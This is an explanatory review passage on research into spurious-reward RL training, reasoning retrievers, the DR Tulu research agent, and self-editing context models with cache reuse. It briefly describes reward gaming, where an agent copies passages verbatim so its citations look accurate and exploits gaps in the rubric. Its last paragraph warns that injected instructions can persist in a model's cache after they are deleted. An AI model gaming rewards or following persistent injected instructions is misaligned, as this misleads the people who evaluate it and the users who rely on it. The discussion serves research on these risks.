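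Wu and colleagues then generated arithmetic problems that no model could have seen, with 5 or 10 steps each, and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on them. Correct rewards produced steady improvement. Random rewards made training unstable, with small gains at best, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined the model's performance. Wu and colleagues accept that clipping favors likely tokens, but think it brings out memorized answers on MATH-500. In the new 10-step problems, a typical token had a probability of about 0.5. The clipping limits for that token are 0.4 and 0.6, and its probability can reach either one, so clipping doesn't favor it in the same way.

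The evidence that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had seen much of MATH-500 is strong. The arithmetic experiment is weaker evidence that this caused the gains, because long calculations differ from competition problems in more ways than being new to the model. Wu's team also had to change the reward, giving partial credit for close answers because the correct ones had so many decimals. Shao's results on AIME 2025 are a closer comparison and are also consistent with contamination, though those questions are much harder than MATH-500.

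Recall of memorized answers does not explain all of the results. Shao's team asked Qwen2.5-Math-7B to convert 999 to base six, a question from MATH-500, and it got the answer wrong. When they changed the number to 1000, 998 or 100, it wrote similar code and got all three right. When they reworded the question as a story about counting objects, it stopped using code. Lambert suggested in Interconnects that Qwen's developers had trained it on questions with the same wording as the test but different numbers. The model would then have learned the method for each type of question along with some of the answers.

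A later paper, *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026), looked for memorization inside the model and identified layers that appear to switch it from reasoning to recalling answers. Strengthening or weakening parts of this circuit could raise or lower the performance that the paper attributed to contamination. But the paper counted a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, which would also include questions the model had learned to solve.

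### Entropy and stronger models

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) challenged the clipping explanation in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. They repeated the random-reward training with Shao's settings and found that clipping affected only about 0.1% of tokens. Performance often improved without clipping and sometimes fell with it. This conflicts with the averages in *Spurious Rewards*, although both teams saw large differences between runs.

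Chen and colleagues also calculated that the ordinary part of the GRPO objective is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. The calculation is less convincing than their training runs because it compares only the sizes of the two terms, not their directions. A small push that always favors likely tokens can add up over hundreds of steps, while large random pushes mostly cancel.

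In their account, clipping mainly affects entropy, a measure of how widely a model spreads its choices. Entropy fell with clipping, meaning the model became more certain, and rose without it. Accuracy could improve in both cases, so a gain does not require greater certainty. Greater certainty is also not enough to produce a gain. When the team trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on harder problems from past AIME competitions, its accuracy fluctuated without much improvement, because becoming more certain does not help a model whose most likely answers are wrong.

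Chen's team argued that the model's strength matters most. They tested R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model trained on the output of the stronger reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. With random rewards and no clipping, its MATH-500 score rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, then collapsed around step 150. It also improved with clipping. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a weaker model that may have seen the same test questions, did not improve similarly.

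To explain this, they calculated how much of the credit due to correct answers goes astray under random rewards. If $n$ of 16 answers are correct, the expected loss is

$$\frac{n(16-n)}{16}$$

This comes to 4 when 8 answers are right and 1.75 when 14 are right, so a strong model loses less. But the loss equals the credit that true rewards would have given. The formula helps explain why strong models are steadier under random rewards, but not why they improve.

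The distilled Llama shows that gains from random rewards are not unique to Qwen-Math, but it does not rule out contamination. Chen and colleagues note that both the original Llama and the model it learned from show signs of having seen MATH-500. The result for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B suggests only that contamination is not enough by itself. *Mirage or Method?* compares many models and tasks and also concludes that surprising results like these depend on how well the model can already do the task.

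In June 2025, Shao's team left the exact mechanism to future work. By February 2026 they were more confident about clipping, and in that month's abstract they presented clipping bias as the explanation. They also added that gains from random rewards "do not reflect genuine capability improvements", which brings them closer to their critics' view.

The explanations are partly compatible. Clipping could make a model favor its most likely answers, and contamination could be one reason those answers are so often right on MATH-500. How much each contributes is still unclear. *Checking the Checkers*, a review from October 2026, attributes the uncertainty to differences in the studies' prompts, clipping settings and models.

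### The advice and who has followed it

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao and colleagues recommend testing on several families of models and using spurious rewards as a control, whichever explanation is right. If a new reward does no better than a random one, the reward is probably not what improved the model. They tried this on two recent methods, one that trains on a single example and one that trains on the model's own majority vote. Both worked well on Qwen models and often failed on others.

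Later researchers have followed the advice unevenly. Wu's team included Llama in their experiments, and Chen's team included the distilled Llama. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) treats training with random rewards as a way to probe what a model can do, and raises the question of whether a successful probe reveals knowledge the model already had or supplies what was missing. *TR-ICRL* (2026) includes the control but runs it on Qwen2.5-7B. Its method puts messages about rewards in the model's prompt instead of training the model. Accurate messages worked better than spurious ones, but even spurious ones worked better than none.

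## Retrievers and agents built and tested on benchmarks

Alongside her training experiments, Shao has built complete systems and compared them with others on benchmarks. These comparisons measure overall performance, but it is often hard to tell which part of a system accounts for the result.

### ReasonIR: practice with harder questions

MassiveDS relied on a small general-purpose model to find passages. In *ReasonIR*, Shao, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained a model for harder searches. For example, someone who asks why a houseplant leans towards the window may need a passage on plant hormones that mentions neither houseplants nor windows. Most retrievers learn from short factual questions that share wording with the right document. Questions in two common training sets average about 20 tokens, while those in BRIGHT, a benchmark of harder searches in 12 subjects, average 194.

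The team gave a language model educational documents and told it to think of background knowledge and realistic problems, then write a difficult question that each document would help answer. In a separate step, the model wrote a "hard negative", a passage that looks relevant but does not help. When asked for both at once, it tended to write short, easy negatives. Training moved each question's vector closer to the helpful document's and further from the others. The team also added questions of 300 to 2,000 words so that the retriever could use long, detailed queries.

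BRIGHT scores run from 0 to 100 and are higher when relevant documents appear near the top of the first ten results. ReasonIR-8B scored 24.4 with the original questions, 29.9 after GPT-4 rewrote them in more detail, and 36.9 when another language model also reordered the results. The last two scores were records at the time. However, the difficult training questions were based on documents from BRIGHT's own collection, so the retriever was trained on material it later had to search.

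Newer systems have outscored it. *Learning to Retrieve via Reinforcement Learning in Embedding Space* (2026) lists scores of up to 28.9 on the original questions. *Learning When to Think* (2026) reports 34.7 for a retriever that does its own reasoning, and *A New Role for Relevance* (2026) reports 53.4 for an agent that searches repeatedly.

### DR Tulu: grading long answers

Shao and Akari Asai led DR Tulu, a deep research agent first released in November 2025. A deep research agent is a model that searches repeatedly, reads what it finds and writes a long answer with citations. Such answers are hard to reward in training because, unlike arithmetic answers, they can't simply be marked right or wrong. A report on a rare disease, for example, can be accurate and still miss the most important trial. People may also disagree about what the report should cover, and a judge needs current sources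 to check it.

Shao and colleagues therefore scored answers with rubrics, lists of criteria for each question. A judge model gives each criterion a mark $j_k$ of 0, 0.5 or 1, and each criterion has a weight $w_k$. The score is

$$S = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, j_k}{\sum_{k:\,w_k>0} w_k}$$

Suppose two criteria have weights of 2 and 1, and a third has a weight of −1 because it describes a fault. An answer that fully meets the first, half meets the second and avoids the fault scores 2.5/3, or 0.83. The same answer with the fault scores 1.5/3, or 0.5.

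A fixed rubric can miss relevant facts, and a model may learn to exploit its gaps. In DR Tulu's training, the rubrics change as the model learns. Before training, a language model searches the web for each question and writes initial criteria from the results. During training, it reads several of the agent's attempts, including what the agent found, and adds criteria for their strengths and faults. For example, if the agent sometimes copies passages word for word to make its citations look accurate, a new criterion can penalize copying.

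The system then drops any new criterion on which all the attempts score the same, since it cannot help rank them. From the rest, the system keeps a limited number with the most varied scores. This suits GRPO, which learns only from differences in score within a group of attempts.

DR Tulu has 8 billion parameters and is built on Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. It was trained first on about 16,000 examples generated by GPT-5, then with the rubrics. The table compares the finished agent with some rivals on four benchmarks that require long answers.

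| System | SQAv2 (scientific literature) | HealthBench | ResearchQA | DeepResearchBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu-8B | 88.3 | 52.8 | 75.7 | 45.4 | 65.6 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 79.6 | 53.8 | 79.2 | 46.9 | 64.9 |
| GPT-5 with search | 74.8 | 59.5 | 78.2 | 50.7 | 65.8 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch-30B | 46.5 | 46.2 | 66.7 | 40.6 | 50.0 |

DR Tulu's small lead over OpenAI Deep Research comes entirely from SQAv2, the test closest to the OpenScholar questions in DR Tulu's training. SQAv2 scores include credit for citations, which Tongyi and the other open research models did not produce. Without SQAv2, DR Tulu's lead over Tongyi falls from 15.6 points to 6.8. Some scores for commercial systems come from samples of only 100 questions. The price difference is much clearer, at about $0.002 per SQAv2 question for DR Tulu and $1.80 for OpenAI's agent.

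Much of the improvement came before reinforcement learning. The original Qwen model averaged 31.9 with the same search tools. The GPT-5 examples raised this to 53.9, and reinforcement learning added the remaining 11.7 points. In a separate test, rubrics that changed during training beat fixed ones by up to 2 points. Both beat random rewards, a control the team included because of *Spurious Rewards*.

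In *DEEPRUBRIC*, another team (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) collects the evidence first and then writes the question and its rubric criteria together, so that the criteria match the question. They report performance comparable to DR Tulu's on three benchmarks with about one-thirteenth of the computing time for reinforcement learning.

An outside test found that DR Tulu performs poorly with bad sources. *DeepStress* (Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet, 2026) replaced the search tool with a language model that wrote a document for each query, and controlled whether the document looked trustworthy, was relevant and was true. DR Tulu answered 59.8% of questions correctly with good documents but only 40.9% when every source looked untrustworthy, though the facts in those sources were still meant to be correct. The share of runs without a properly marked answer rose from 10.8% to 34.6%, so caution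 alone does not explain the drop. When the documents were false, DR Tulu gave a wrong answer 59.1% of the time. The questions had short answers and each search returned only one document, so the results may not apply to the long reports DR Tulu was built to write.

Searching the live web also made training expensive. The original DR Tulu needed about $5,000 in search fees per run, according to *Introducing DR Tulu 2*, the Allen Institute for AI's December 1, 2026 announcement of its successor. For *DR Tulu 2*, Chen, Faria and colleagues (Shao was fourth of twelve authors) collected web pages in advance and had a 4-billion-parameter model search this local copy during training. Search fees fell from $4,548 with the live web to $17.52, and the average wait for searches fell from 186 seconds to 0.8 per attempt. In tests on the live web, the model scored 27.5% before training, 35.4% after training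 on the live web, and 38.2% after training on the local copy.

### Context as an editable file

An agent that works for hours accumulates more text than it can keep in its context. Most systems leave this problem to the harness, the ordinary software around the model. When the context is nearly full, a typical harness has the model summarize the old text, then replaces that text with the summary. This can lose details. In one of Shao's tests, the model had to keep certain lines word for word, and summaries sometimes lost or altered them.

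In September 2026, Shao and colleagues introduced Context Language Models (CLMs), which manage the text themselves. A CLM has its context in a file and can edit that file with ordinary programming commands. The edited text is what the model reads on its next turn. If the model leaves the file alone, its new output goes at the end as usual. With $c_t$ for the context at turn $t$, $f$ for the model and $\oplus$ for joining two texts, the difference is

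$$\text{ordinary model: } c_{t+1} = c_t \oplus f(c_t), \qquad \text{CLM: } c_{t+1} = f(c_t)$$

Existing models could work this way without further training. In one run, a model wrote a loop that replaced useless search results with one-line notes. In another, it defined a function for shortening old results and used it 37 times. A model managing several other agents kept a scoreboard of their progress and edited it 163 times, while its context stayed between 6,000 and 8,000 tokens.

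Users can also tell a CLM how to manage its context. Shao's team had a stronger model write and revise instructions for a task that involved storing long values and recalling them exactly. On new examples, the best instructions raised accuracy from 38.3% to 74.2%.

Editing earlier text can make a model's server do extra computation. The server caches intermediate calculations for the text it has already processed, and can reuse them if new text is only added at the end. After an edit in the middle, a standard server must redo everything from that point on, because the calculations for each token depend on the text before it. In the paper's example of a 20,000-token context, a turn after an edit in the middle takes about four times as much computation as one that only adds text, and a turn after an edit at the start takes 7.7 times as much. A CLM saves computation only if its edits shorten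 later turns enough to make up for this.

BrowseComp-Plus has 830 difficult research questions and a fixed collection of documents to search. With a context limit of about 32,000 tokens, Qwen3.6-27B answered 59.4% of the questions correctly as a CLM and about 53% with a summarizing harness, the strongest rival. The CLM also used 21.5% less computation.

The CLM's advantage in accuracy may depend on a tight token limit. On ten software tasks that ran for up to 12 hours each, the same model scored 44.6 as a CLM and 42.3 with summaries when the limit was 32,000 tokens. At 128,000 tokens, the scores were 47.3 and 47.8. The CLM still used about a third less computation at the higher limit.

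### Rewarding cheaper successes

Shao and colleagues then trained a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, to manage its context better. A reward for every edit or deletion could teach it to make pointless edits or throw away useful information. The team instead gave extra credit to correct attempts that used less computation. If $c_i$ is the cost of a correct attempt and $\bar{c}$ is the average cost of the correct attempts at the same question, the efficiency score is

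$$A_i^{\text{eff}} = \frac{\bar{c} - c_i}{\bar{c}}$$

with limits of −1 and 1. Three correct attempts that cost 1, 2 and 3 units have an average cost of 2, so their scores are 0.5, 0 and −0.5. Failed attempts score 0, and so does a lone correct attempt, which has nothing to be compared with.

Training adds a quarter of this efficiency score to the usual GRPO score. With rewards of 1 and 0, GRPO scores correct attempts at least 2 points above failed ones, so the efficiency score can never raise an efficient failure above an inefficient success. Training separately penalizes malformed output and failed tool calls.

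The table gives the results on BrowseComp-Plus before and after training. A PFLOP is a quadrillion arithmetic operations.

| Method | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | PFLOPs per question before | PFLOPs per question after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarizing harness | 34.7 | 42.1 | 4.01 | 2.19 |
| CLM | 28.8 | 42.5 | 1.52 | 1.34 |

The CLM improved more, but mainly because it started lower. After training, the two methods were 0.4 points apart, or about three questions out of 830. The CLM's advantage was that it used 39% less computation, though training had narrowed that gap by cutting the summarizing harness's computation by 45% and the CLM's by 12%.

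The team trained the CLM with the efficiency score but gave the summarizing harness only the reward for correct answers. In a further test, the efficiency score also made the harness more efficient, so part of the efficiency gap in the table may come from the difference in rewards. The team also did not count editing turns toward the CLM's turn limit. Starting scores varied with the set-up too, and in another of the paper's experiments the untrained 9B model scored 39.9% as a CLM and 37.7% with summaries.

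When builders test their own system, the results can show that it works under the conditions they describe, and can isolate the effect of one part if the builders change only that part. The results are weaker evidence that the system is better than its rivals, because the builders choose the tests and limits and may know how to get the best from their own design. Shao's team reduced this problem by giving every method the same underlying model and using the rivals' original code where possible. The team also released its own code, so other researchers can repeat the comparison with different limits.

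### Reusing calculations after an edit

To reduce the computation needed for editing, Shao and colleagues developed Suffix Cache Reuse. When a context has parts A, B and C and the model replaces B with a shorter version, a standard server keeps its calculations for A and recomputes the rest. Suffix Cache Reuse also keeps the calculations for C, adjusts them for C's new position and processes only the new B. On BrowseComp-Plus, the method cut computation by 35% with about the same accuracy.

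However, the calculations for C are out of date, because the server made them when the old B was still there. Shao and colleagues suggest that this can even help, since they may preserve useful information from the deleted text.

But the old information can also mislead the model. In *Models Take Notes at Prefill*, Li (2026) tested a rule that lets a customer cancel an order only while its status is "pending". He changed the status to "shipped" and updated the calculations for that word, but not for the text after it. The model still allowed the cancellation because it had computed the answer when it first read the text and stored it in the calculations for later words. The status itself accounted for less than 1% of the decision.

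When Qwen3-8B reasoned step by step before answering, it checked the status again and followed the edit, but otherwise it ignored the edit. Adding a clear correction at the end of the context worked with or without this reasoning.

Li's edit is close to what Suffix Cache Reuse does, so the two results seem to conflict. One likely explanation is that Shao's team let the model reason before it acted. Their agents also often removed irrelevant search results, which is safer than reversing a fact that a later decision depends on. Only about a third of the extra text that the method reused came from edits to the context. The rest came from steps where the server routinely removed the model's earlier reasoning. The benchmark result is therefore good evidence for this kind of research task, but not for tasks where a single changed fact should reverse a decision.

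The method is also more approximate in Qwen3.6-27B than in the example of A, B and C. In 48 of its 64 layers, the model keeps a running summary of the text instead of separate calculations for each token. Suffix Cache Reuse continues from the old summary in those layers, so only the other 16 process the edit directly.

Recalculating a small part of the text that follows a deleted passage may be a good compromise. In *Budgeted KV-Cache Repair for Evolving Contexts*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) deleted passages, then recalculated only the parts of the remaining text most relevant to the next question. When the deletion changed the correct answer, recalculating 2% of the later text gave 89.6% to 100% accuracy across five models. On ordinary research questions, recalculating 5% scored within 0.1 points of recalculating everything, while adjusting positions alone did worse.

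Shao and colleagues warn that an editable context can carry forward injected or self-written instructions. Deleting such an instruction from the file might not end its influence if the server keeps calculations made while it was there. Yu and colleagues caution that a partly repaired cache may still contain deleted information, and that a correct answer does not prove the information is gone.
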